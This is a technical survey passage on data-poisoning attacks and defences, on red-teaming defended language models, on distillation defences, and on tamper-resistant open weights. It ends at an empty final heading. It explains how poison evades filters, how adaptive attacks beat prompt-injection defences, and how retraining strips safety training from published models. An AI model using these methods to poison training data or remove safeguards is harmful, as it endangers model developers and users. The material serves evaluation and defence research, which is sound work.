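When a model adapts to its test inputs, the attacker can still do some damage directly, because the model has to classify the altered inputs. Poisoned training data does damage only through the trained weights, so the attacker has to predict the outcome of an entire training run. Poisoning should therefore be the setting where hypergradients are most likely to justify their computation.

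Poisoning attacks have different goals. A *targeted* attack tries to make the trained model misclassify one chosen test image. A *backdoor* attack trains the model to react to a trigger pattern, which the attacker later adds to an input. An *indiscriminate* attack lowers accuracy on ordinary data, and most comparisons between gradient methods concern this kind. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_p\ L\big(V,\theta^*(p)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(p)\in\arg\min_\theta\ L(D\cup p,\theta).$$

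Here $D$ is the clean training data, $p$ the poisoned examples, and $V$ a validation set that stands in for the unknown test data. The attacker's budget is the number of poisoned examples, usually given as a percentage of the clean ones. To score an attack, the tester trains a new model from scratch on $D$ and $p$ and measures its accuracy on clean test data.

### Implicit and unrolled gradients

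In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov poisoned support vector machines, classifiers whose training problem is convex. As Lu and colleagues explain, the attack finds how one poisoned point shifts the weights by using implicit differentiation, a method that suits a learner with a well-defined optimum. Muñoz-González and colleagues extended poisoning to neural networks in 2017 with the back-gradient attack, which unrolls a limited number of training steps. Both attacks design the poisoned points one at a time.

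The total-gradient attack that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2022 returns to the implicit formula and solves the linear system with conjugate gradients. It also replaces the individual points with a generator, a small network that turns clean images into poisoned ones:

1. Train a classifier on the clean data, and train the generator to reproduce its input.
2. Pass some of the training images and their labels through the generator. The outputs are the poisoned images, which keep their original labels.
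3. Change the generator's weights by one step along the hypergradient.
4. Train the classifier for 20 steps on the clean and poisoned data, then return to step 2.

The attack adjusts the generator instead of the images, so its running time does not grow with the number of poisoned images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed on MNIST with 3% poison (1,260 images). The min-max attack uses the shortcut described earlier of giving both sides the same loss.

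| Attack | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Hours for the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Min-max | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 | 63 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 2,153 |
| Total gradient | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 75 |

The back-gradient attack took 90 days on the convolutional network and caused about nine extra errors on 10,000 test images. It designs its points one by one and flips their labels, while the total-gradient attack uses a generator to coordinate all its images. Because the two attacks differ in much more than how they compute the gradient, this result does not show that implicit differentiation is better than unrolling.

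Other experiments in the same paper separate some of these factors. Skipping the step that trains the generator to reproduce its input reduced the drop on the convolutional network from 1.11 to 0.41 points. Keeping the classifier up to date mattered even more. When Lu and colleagues left the classifier at its clean weights but still used the hypergradient, the fully connected network lost only 0.02 points. One classifier step per attack step raised this to 1.01, and 20 raised it to 1.50. Reversing the ratio, with 20 attack steps per classifier step, gave the largest drop, 1.71, but needed ten times as much computation.

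The total-gradient attack also failed when it used the shared-loss shortcut. It lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 0.02 points and slightly raised the accuracy of both networks.

The total-gradient attack also missed damaging poison. Images designed against the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, while images designed against logistic regression lowered it by 2.79. An attacker who knows the model and optimises perfectly should never do worse than one who transfers poison from a different model. The attack's results on neural networks are also open to doubt because, as Engstrom and colleagues point out, implicit methods lose their correctness guarantees on large, non-convex models.

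Testers should also avoid shrinking the training set to save time. Muñoz-González and colleagues reported good results for the back-gradient attack with 1,000 training images, but Lu and colleagues found it much less effective on the full data set. They also found that it became less effective as the training set grew, with the poison kept at 3%.

### Short unrolling and gradient matching

Designers of targeted attacks mostly chose cheaper methods. MetaPoison, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2020, unrolls only a few training steps and averages the resulting gradients over many partly trained models. Geiping and colleagues went further in 2021 with gradient matching, in a paper called *Witches' Brew*. Their attack neither retrains the model nor differentiates through training. It works as follows:

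1. Train a model on clean data and freeze it.
2. Compute the gradient $g_{\mathrm{adv}}$ that would move its weights towards the attacker's goal, such as misclassifying the chosen image.
3. Alter the poisoned images until their ordinary training gradient $g_p$ points in the same direction, by minimising

$$1-\frac{g_{\mathrm{adv}}\cdot g_p}{\lVert g_{\mathrm{adv}}\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}.$$

Training on these images also moves the learner towards the attacker's goal. This probably suits targeted attacks, because changing the answer for one image may need only a small change in the weights, and the frozen model still approximates the learner well after a small change. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy on all images has to change the weights much more.

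The direct comparisons use indiscriminate poisoning, which neither method was built for, so they do not settle which is better for targeted attacks. Lu and colleagues adapted MetaPoison with two unrolled steps and 24 models, and found that it ran faster than the total-gradient attack but lowered accuracy much less. With 3% poison on CIFAR-10, MetaPoison lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, by 2.05 points in 108 hours. The total-gradient attack lowered it by 5.54 points in 162 hours, with the work split across eight graphics cards. On a smaller convolutional network, the drops were 1.13 points in 35 hours and 4.29 points in 42 hours, respectively.

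Gradient matching did slightly better than the total-gradient attack on the ResNet-18, where *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) measured a drop of 6.01 points. It also did better on all three MNIST models with 3% poison. On the fully connected network, for example, it caused a drop of 2.82 points, compared with 1.50 for the total-gradient attack. The paper gives no running times for gradient matching, but each update needs only one frozen model and no linear system. So a heuristic attack could match or beat a hypergradient attack even though the poison affects the model only through training.

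### Choosing the bad model first

Poisoning changes a model's weights indirectly, so its results can be compared with those of changing the weights directly. Gradient-based parameter corruption moves the weights directly, up to a set distance in a harmful direction. It lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by 21.69 points. Lu, Kamath and Yu asked whether training on poisoned data could produce the same corrupted weights.

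Their attack, Gradient Cancelling, refines an earlier attack by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang. The attacker first picks the bad weights $w$, usually by parameter corruption. Training can settle at $w$ only if the average gradient there is zero, so the attacker adjusts the poisoned examples to cancel the pull of the clean ones:

$$\min_p\ \tfrac12\,\big\lVert g_D(w)+\varepsilon\,g_p(w)\big\rVert^2.$$

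Here $g_D$ and $g_p$ are the average gradients over the clean and poisoned data, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoned examples per clean one. The attack starts from the same optimality condition as implicit differentiation but keeps $w$ fixed throughout. It therefore needs no retraining or hypergradient, and counts as heuristic. It also cannot guarantee that training will reach $w$.

An attacker with a given amount of poison cannot reach some targets. Suppose a logistic regression has a single weight and no intercept, and every clean example has the value 1 and a positive label. Any negative weight misclassifies all of them. At $w=-1$, each clean example pulls the weight up with a gradient of size 0.73, while a poisoned example can pull it down by at most 0.28. The attacker would need 2.6 poisoned examples for every clean one to hold the weight there.

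The target $w=-0.1$ does the same damage and is much easier to reach. Each clean example now pulls with 0.525, but a poisoned example with the value −12.8 and a positive label pulls the other way with 2.78. Nineteen poisoned examples per 100 clean ones are therefore enough, but they lie far outside the range of the clean data. If the attacker must keep all values between −1 and 1, the strongest possible pull is 0.475, and the attack needs 111 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones.

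Lu and colleagues derive a threshold of this kind for many classifiers. Least-squares regression has none if the attacker may choose any values, because the pull of a poisoned point can grow without limit. For the ResNet-18, they estimate that reaching the corrupted weights takes about 1.3 poisoned images per clean one. Gradient Cancelling did a lot of damage with far fewer. The table gives the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, in points:

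| Attack | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gradient | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| Gradient matching | 6.01 | 7.62 | 9.80 |
| Gradient Cancelling | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |

At a 3% poisoning rate, the attack falls well short of its target weights but still does more than twice as much damage as the other attacks. The total-gradient attack does nearly as much damage when there are as many poisoned images as clean ones.

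Much of Gradient Cancelling's strength may come from extreme values, as the small example suggests. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data on MNIST, the accuracy drop at 3% poisoning shrank from 22.79 to 11.28 points for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the convolutional network. The clipped attack still beat the other two attacks.

### Exact gradients of a whole training run

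Engstrom and colleagues returned to hypergradients in 2025, this time without approximating the response. Their REPLAY algorithm, which stores a few training states and recomputes the rest, returns the exact derivative of the final model's loss with respect to every poisoned pixel. They allowed the attacker to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%. The attack repeats the following steps:

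1. Train a new model on the current data, with a random starting point and a random order of examples.
2. Measure its loss on a batch of validation images and compute the metagradient.
3. Move the poisoned images and their labels one signed step in the direction that raises this loss.
4. Clip the pixels to the valid range and make sure that each label is still a valid set of class probabilities.

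Each round uses a new training run, so the poison cannot depend on one particular set of random numbers. It lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%, which is below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on the unaltered images. Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one point under the same limit on pixel values.

A tester who tried only Gradient Cancelling would have concluded that this learner was almost immune. The result is strong evidence that an exact metagradient can find poison that a good heuristic misses, but other differences between the attacks may have contributed to the gap. The metagradient attack changed labels as well as pixels, whereas the designers of Gradient Cancelling used it to change only the images. The metagradient attack also trains a model in every round, unlike Gradient Cancelling, and the comparison does not equalise compute.

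The rival attack's result is also weaker than the 13.73 points in the earlier paper. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their requirement that poisoned images stay valid. Clipping did reduce the damage on MNIST, but only by about 40% to 50%. Either the requirement matters much more on CIFAR-10, or the different network and training settings also weakened the attack.

### When an exact gradient is useless

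The metagradient attack also required the changes to the training procedure mentioned earlier. REPLAY computes the exact metagradients of standard training, but Engstrom and colleagues found that these are of little use because the final loss changes too erratically with the training data.

To see how a correct gradient can mislead, suppose an attacker wants to raise the loss

$$f(z)=z+0.01\sin(1000z).$$

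The loss rises steadily with $z$, apart from a ripple too small to matter. But the exact derivative is $1+10\cos(1000z)$, which ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative at 47% of all points. An attacker who follows it will stop on the nearest ripple. Comparing the loss at two points 0.1 apart would give a slope between 0.8 and 1.2, which is a much better guide.

*Metasmoothness* measures how far a training procedure is free of this problem. The tester picks a random direction in which to perturb the training data and trains three models, one on the original data, one with a perturbation of size $h$ and one with a perturbation of size $2h$. For each weight $i$, let $\theta_i^0$, $\theta_i^h$ and $\theta_i^{2h}$ be its values in the three models. The score is

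$$\hat S=\sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\ \mathrm{sign}\big(\theta_i^h-\theta_i^0\big)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\theta_i^{2h}-\theta_i^h\big),\qquad d_i=\big|\theta_i^{2h}-\theta_i^0\big|.$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. It rises when a weight keeps moving in the same direction and falls when a weight turns back. If one weight takes the values 0, 1 and 3 and another takes 0, 2 and 1, the score is $(3-1)/4=0.5$. Computing the score requires no metagradient, so researchers can use it to tell an erratic learner from a mistake in the gradient code.

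Engstrom and colleagues compared many ways to train a small residual network and found that metasmoothness predicted how well metagradients could raise the validation loss. Widening the network, placing batch normalisation before the activation functions and scaling down the final layer's output all helped. The team also replaced max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, with average pooling. The smoothest procedures were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones.

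An attacker usually cannot choose how the victim trains, so Engstrom and colleagues trained a corresponding standard learner on the poison they had designed using the smooth one. The standard learner's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, which was most of the damage the poison did to the smooth learner. This is a transfer attack with the smooth learner as the surrogate, and it shows how a tester can use exact gradients against a learner whose own gradients are useless. The 10.2-point drop is the relevant figure for the standard learner, but an attack that dealt with its erratic loss directly might lower its accuracy further.

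### Learners that filter their data

The learners described so far had no defence against poison. The most common defence is data sanitisation, which removes suspicious examples before or during training. A loss filter removes the examples that the model fits worst, while an influence filter removes those with the largest estimated effect on the model. Sever, by Diakonikolas and colleagues, computes each example's gradient, finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, and removes the examples whose gradients are furthest from the average in that direction.

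Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed attacks against such filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. According to Lu and colleagues, one of these attacks first trains a bad target model on data with many flipped labels. The attacker then searches for points that have a high loss under the current model but a low loss under the target. Once training has moved the model towards the target, it fits the poisoned points well, so a loss filter is unlikely to remove them.

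The idea depends on finding a suitable target. On MNIST without a filter, logistic regression lost 2.79 points under this attack, matching the total-gradient attack, but the fully connected network lost only 0.22 points and the convolutional network 0.06. Flipping labels barely affects neural networks, so it does not produce a suitable target. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as clean ones, the two networks lost no more than 0.1 points. Gradient Cancelling avoids this difficulty by using parameter corruption, which changes the weights directly.

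Lu and colleagues tested the total-gradient attack against several filters without redesigning it for any of them. A loss filter that removed 3% of the data barely helped, reducing the convolutional network's drop in accuracy from 1.11 to 1.10 points. An influence filter did no better on that network. Sever was more effective, and the later paper also used it against Gradient Cancelling. The table gives the drops in accuracy on MNIST with 3% poison, using the clipped version of Gradient Cancelling.

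| Learner | Total gradient | Total gradient with Sever | Gradient Cancelling | Gradient Cancelling with Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.13 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Fully connected network | 1.50 | 1.32 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 0.98 | 5.87 | 4.36 |

The heuristic attack did more damage to all three learners with the filter in place than the hypergradient attack did without a filter. Clipping also made Gradient Cancelling harder to filter. On logistic regression, Sever recovered 9.98 points from the unclipped attack but only 1.62 from the clipped one. An attacker who expects a filter may lose little by avoiding extreme values.

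This is the closest the studies cited here come to comparing attack methods on the same defended learner. None compares implicit, unrolled and heuristic attacks on one such learner at equal compute. A tester who wants to know whether a hypergradient is needed has to run that comparison, giving each attack the same number of poisoned examples, the same limits on their values and the same freedom to change labels.

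A defence can also lower accuracy by more than it recovers under attack. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a vote, which makes it possible to certify individual predictions. Lu and colleagues found that, with 0.8% poison, splitting the data into 1,200 parts reduced the convolutional network's loss of accuracy from 2.77 to 1.66 points. But the split had already lowered its accuracy on clean data from 99.13% to 95.53%, so the undefended network was still more accurate under this attack.

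### A hypergradient attack on regression

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested filters with an unrolled attack. Regression models predict a number, such as a house price or the interest rate on a loan, and the attacker may change both the inputs and the numbers to be predicted. The attacker knows the data and the learner but not the defence, and maximises

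$$\alpha\,L\big(V,\theta^*(p)\big)-(1-\alpha)\,R(p),$$

where $R$ estimates the risk of detection and $\alpha$ sets the balance. With $\alpha=1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and with $\alpha=0.1$ mostly about stealth. For a single poisoned point with error $r$ relative to the clean model, the penalty is proportional to $(r^2-\sigma^2)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the typical error of clean points. It is zero when the point lies one standard deviation from the clean prediction. If the noise is normally distributed, about a third of the clean points lie further out, so a filter that removes the largest errors will discard many clean points first.

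The attack unrolls between 30 and 100 training steps, the same number as the learner takes in the final test. It therefore differentiates through the full training run, but only that of the *undefended* learner. Although it uses a hypergradient, it is a fixed attack by the definitions used here because it does not adapt to the defence.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used four data sets with between 253 and 9,868 training examples, poisoned up to 45% of them, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They tested linear regression on all four and small neural networks on two. Their baselines were Sever, Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight, and TRIM, which repeatedly retrains on the examples with the smallest errors. They measured each defence by how much it reduced the error of the poisoned model:

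$$\text{gain}=100\times\frac{E_{\text{undefended}}-E_{\text{defended}}}{E_{\text{undefended}}}.$$

A defence that lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.40 has a gain of 20%, and one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.60 has a gain of −20%.

Most defences had a negative gain against the stealthiest attack. Even against the attack that wasn't designed to avoid detection, some helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up around 24% of the data, even though it was given the number of poisoned points. By then the poison had shifted the model so far that clean points could have larger errors than poisoned ones.

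The filter settings probably exaggerate these failures when little of the data is poisoned. To prepare for up to 45% poisoned data, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set the filters to reject 40% of the examples. If only 10% are poisoned, such a filter must discard at least a third of the clean examples, even if it finds every poisoned one. Stealth also weakened the attack on the undefended model, whose error fell as $\alpha$ decreased. The study compares defences and degrees of stealth but no rival attacks, so it does not show that a hypergradient was necessary.

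The same paper proposes a defence called BayesClean, which needs no estimate of how much data is poisoned. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and rejects examples whose values are too far from $\mu$. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when more than about 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned. Proda, another filter, worked well only at low levels of poison, as did TRIM and Sever. DUTI, which relies on a small set of trusted examples, also did well except on the housing data.

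These results are weaker evidence about BayesClean than about the defences that failed, because the attack was not adapted to BayesClean. An adaptive attack could start from BayesClean's published rule, which accepts a value $y$ if $|y|\le|\mu+0.5s|$. With a prediction of $\mu=2$ and a standard deviation of $s=1$, the rule accepts everything from −2.5 to 2.5, although −2.5 is 4.5 standard deviations below the prediction. If the software follows this formula, an attacker could place poisoned values far below the prediction without the filter removing them.

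An adaptive hypergradient attack on a filter gets no gradient from the filter's selection of training examples, as with RMC. A removed example gets no gradient because it no longer affects the model. The attacker can treat the selection as fixed for one step, differentiate through training on the remaining examples, and then run the filter again. To bring rejected examples back, the attack needs an extra term such as the stealth penalty, but based on the actual filter's rule.

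## Testing defended language models

An attacker gets no gradient from a data filter's choices, and the same problem arises with language models at almost every stage. So testers have mostly replaced the hypergradient with search, reinforcement learning or training the follower.

### Where the gradient stops

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change a word by a small amount the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter. A gradient can show which change to a token's internal representation would raise the attacker's loss, but there may be no token with the changed representation. Trying every prompt is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens. SALT, the training method of Zuo and colleagues, avoided this problem by perturbing the representations directly,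 which a user who can only type text cannot do.

The output causes a similar problem. The model usually samples each token from a probability distribution, so a small change to the probabilities either leaves the text unchanged or replaces a whole token. The attacker's goal is also hard to express as a smooth loss. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) points out that attackers cannot optimise harm directly and have to use proxies. A common proxy is the probability that the model starts by agreeing to the request, but this is a weak indicator of whether the rest of the answer is harmful.

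A deployed defence may consist of several systems, such as a prompt filter, the main model and an answer filter. An attacker can't differentiate through the text these systems pass to each other or through a filter's decision to block or allow. If the defence responds with a fine-tuning run, the attacker would need a metagradient through the whole run for every step of the attack.

### Learning from the outcome

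Reinforcement learning avoids all of these derivatives. The attacker trains a model $q_\phi$ that writes prompts, sends each prompt $x$ to the defended system, and gives the system's answer $y$ a reward $R(x,y)$. The gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(x)\big].$$

The only derivative on the right-hand side is of the attacker's own model. The reward comes after every filter has acted, so the estimate already includes the effect of the defence's response. However, the estimate can be very noisy. If one prompt in 200 succeeds and only successes earn a reward, 100 attempts have a 61% chance of producing no success and therefore no gradient.

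Search depends on the number of attempts in the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tests models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but 66% at the largest query budget. Nasr and colleagues also used tailored attacks to defeat most of the prompt-level defences they tested.

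Searches of arXiv found no 2026 paper that tests a defended language model by differentiating through its response. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* comes closest, but it only formulates the full bilevel problem. Engstrom and colleagues computed metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters, so model size is not the only obstacle. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* also uses hypergradients to balance two objectives in the continued pretraining of language models, but its poisoning attacks are on small classifiers of handwritten digits.

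Often the tester does not need a hypergradient. When a developer releases a model's outputs or weights and the attacker then trains on them, the attacker moves last. The defender must therefore anticipate the attacker's response, and the tester must train the follower, which is the attacker's model, well.

### The distillation game

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Companies that sell access to a model may want to prevent this, especially when its outputs include *reasoning traces*, the written steps that lead to an answer. Some defences alter the traces so that a student learns less from them, but the teacher must remain useful to ordinary customers.

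Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, model this as a Stackelberg game. The original teacher has an output distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The defender leads by choosing a released version, $\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}$. The student follows by giving some of the released outputs more weight in training, which produces an effective distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}$. If $v(x,y)$ is the value to the student of output $y$ for prompt $x$, the game is

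$$\min_{\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}}\big[v(x,y)\big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\varepsilon,\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{rel}})\le\rho.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged here over prompts. It is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the teacher useful. The limit $\rho$ restricts how selective the student can be. A *passive* student has $\rho=0$ and trains on everything equally.

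To find the student's best response, Allouah and colleagues replace the limit $\rho$ with a penalty of strength $1/\eta$. Let $\pi_\eta$ be the released distribution reweighted in proportion to $e^{\eta v}$, and let $Z$ be the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. For a single prompt and any choice $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[v]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{rel}})=\frac1\eta\Big[\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_\eta)\Big].$$

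The student cannot change $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the student's best choice is $\pi=\pi_\eta$, which weights each output by $e^{\eta v}$.

The attack also needs an estimate of $v$. Allouah and colleagues use

$$v(x,y)=-\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $L$ for its loss on held-out problems. A small training step of size $\alpha$ on this output lowers the held-out loss by about $\alpha v$. The adaptive student trains as follows:

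1. Take a small batch of the teacher's traces and compute the gradient of the held-out loss.
2. Calculate $v$ for each trace.
3. Weight the traces in proportion to $e^{\eta v}$, so that the weights in the batch add up to 1.
4. Take one training step on the weighted batch, then repeat with the updated student.

With $\eta=0.5$, as in the experiments, two traces with values of 3 and −1 would get weights of 88% and 12%. A trace's value is a derivative through a single training step. Computing the trace's effect on the finished student would require a metagradient through the whole run, so this student is the best response only for the assumed values and limits.

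The defender can use the same formula with the sign reversed, making an output less likely the more the student would learn from it. Savani and colleagues introduced antidistillation sampling (ADS) in 2025, which approximates this by estimating how each token would affect a smaller stand-in for the student. Allouah and colleagues propose Product-of-Experts (PoE), a defence that takes less compute. It mixes the token probabilities of the teacher and the stand-in and needs no gradients.

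They tested both defences on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. The teacher had seven billion parameters and the student had three billion. The student came from a different model family than the stand-in. The passive and adaptive students trained on the same traces. All figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Problems | Defence | Teacher accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Relative gain | Generation time |
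|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | 57.2% | 56.7% | −1% | 1× |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82.1% | 34.3% | 51.5% | 50% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | PoE | 81.6% | 39.3% | 49.5% | 26% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1% | 1× |
| MATH | ADS | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 50% | 3.9× |
| MATH | PoE | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 44% | 2.3× |

Against ADS, the adaptive student was about 50% more accurate than the passive one on both benchmarks. The gain against PoE was smaller. On GSM8K, ADS seemed to lower the student's accuracy by 23 points under the passive test, but by only about 5 under the adaptive one. ADS's five-point lead over PoE under the passive test became a two-point deficit under the adaptive one, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements. PoE also takes much less time to run.

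The MATH results need a different baseline, the same student model trained only on questions and final answers, which reached 11.3% in a separate experiment. A passive attacker who already had the answers would therefore have done better without the defended traces, but the adaptive student still gained a little from them.

Teacher accuracy does not fully measure usefulness either. Allouah and colleagues examined a defence by Ma and colleagues that rewrites traces. The defence reportedly reduced student accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6% while slightly raising the teacher's. In the published training data, the rewriting had cut the median trace from 240 words to two, which would leave almost nothing for a customer who wants to check the reasoning.

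### Why the measured leakage is a lower bound

Allouah and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. Their student only reweights traces it already has. An attacker who can also choose prompts, ask again or edit the traces could recover at least as much. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound for the same reason.

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found stronger attacks on ADS using the same three models and GSM8K. They first deleted repetitive passages from the traces, which takes no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence. This alone significantly raised student accuracy. At the stronger defence settings, training on the teacher's traces had made the student worse in the original test, but it improved the student once the repetitions were deleted.

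They then let the attacker ask again when the teacher's answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as prompts, the student recovered almost all of its accuracy at the three weakest of five defence settings. Letting the attacker also choose the first token of each response raised accuracy by about another five points, and with enough queries the student nearly matched one trained on undefended outputs at all five settings.

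Repeated queries are a realistic assumption because ADS also makes the teacher less accurate for customers, who will retry failed questions. Libon and colleagues propose giving the attacker as many queries per prompt as a customer would need on average to get a correct answer, so a stronger defence allows the attacker more queries. If customers need 1.4 queries on average, an attacker with 5,000 prompts gets 7,000 queries.

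Simple cleaning worked less well for Allouah and colleagues. When they removed traces with long repetitions or characters from an unexpected script, the passive student gained 2.6 points against ADS and 5.5 against PoE, but remained 15.7 and 12.7 points behind the adaptive student. They discarded whole traces, whereas Libon and colleagues deleted only the repetitive passages and kept the surrounding reasoning, which may explain the difference. Neither group tested cleaning and reweighting together.

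### Weights that resist retraining

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model, and a short training run on harmful examples can stop it from refusing harmful requests. Some developers try to prevent this by training the model against a simulated attacker before release. The defender moves first, and the attacker responds with a training run.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) proposed a method of this kind called TAR. In an inner loop, a simulated attacker retrains a copy of the model. In the outer loop, the defender measures how safe the retrained copy is and changes the original weights so that such retraining leaves the model safer, while trying to preserve its ordinary abilities.

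The outer loop calls for a hypergradient through the retraining, but Tamirisa and colleagues considered that this might not be feasible. They used a first-order approximation instead. If retraining changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'=\theta+\delta(\theta)$, the exact gradient of the safety loss $L$ is

$$\Big(I+\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla L(\theta').$$

The first-order approximation treats $\delta$ as a constant and keeps only $\nabla L(\theta')$, so it assumes that any shift in the starting weights remains in full after retraining. Suppose instead that each retraining step moves a weight 1% of the way towards the value the attacker wants. If the defender shifts the starting weight by 1, then 0.37 of that shift remains after 100 steps and less than 0.01 after 500.

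*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) derives a bound on this error relative to the exact gradient. For a real attack of $T$ steps, a simulated one of $T_{\mathrm{sim}}\le T$ steps and a small learning rate $\eta$,

$$\text{relative error}\le \eta\big(M_-T+M_+G\,(T-T_{\mathrm{sim}})\big)+O(\eta^2).$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ bound the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's losses, and $G$ bounds the ratio of their gradients. The first term comes from treating $\delta$ as constant, and it grows with every step the attacker takes. The second term disappears if the simulated attack is as long as the real one.

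The same paper uses the bound to argue for longer simulated attacks. Its method, PATCHER, makes them practical to compute by reusing one simulated change in the weights for several defence updates. In its main test, a small language model trained with PATCHER answered 18.2% of harmful requests after the attacker retrained it, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training and 91.2% for one trained with TAR. When the attacker used a different set of harmful examples, the figures were 71.4%, 76.1% and 97.0%, so PATCHER's advantage over ordinary safety training fell from 37.8 to 4.7 percentage points.

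### Changing the attacker's training settings

A tester of published weights needs to differentiate only through ordinary training. Testing is still difficult because retraining has many settings, and a defence may work against some and fail against others.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which tries to turn the model's internal representations of harmful material into noise. For RepNoise, they kept the original model, code and settings, but shuffled the training examples and repeated each attack with five random seeds. In several cases, the most harmful of the five results was almost as harmful as that of an undefended model. For TAR, they repeated three attacks that had failed or only partly succeeded in the original tests. For each attack, the most successful of five runs recovered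 most of the suppressed knowledge.

Qi and colleagues also found why some attacks on TAR had failed. The first retraining steps produced extremely large gradients, which probably damaged the model, and more stable training settings largely removed the protection. This resembles gradient masking, since the defence had disrupted the attacker's optimiser but retraining could still reach the harmful weights. Retraining on unrelated material also restored much of the suppressed knowledge, so the defence had hidden it instead of removing it.

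RepNoise's results vary between runs. An appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the defence, reports that it survived three passes through the attacker's data with one seed but failed within one pass with another, at the same learning rate. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found harmfulness scores of 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2 for RepNoise in three runs of one test, while another defence, BECON, scored between 32.9 and 34.3. RepNoise looked far better than BECON in the first run and worse in the other two.

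An average over such runs can understate the risk, because an attacker can retrain several times and keep the most harmful model. TAR's main result was an average over 28 attacks, and Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 in its biosecurity test used the same method and data with different settings.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, searched the settings systematically by applying nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, usually trying 40 configurations of each attack on each model. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%, since a model that answers every request is less dangerous if it has lost its abilities. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under its most harmful attack.

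TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without TAR. But before any attack, it had reduced the general-knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18, partly because the model no longer followed the requested answer format.

Some defences worked against limited attackers. Hossain and colleagues tuned one called Booster against an attack of at most 64 training steps in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. On one model with eight billion parameters, this lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 on each of three models for every configuration of Booster and TAR they tried.

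## Checking the attack and reporting the result

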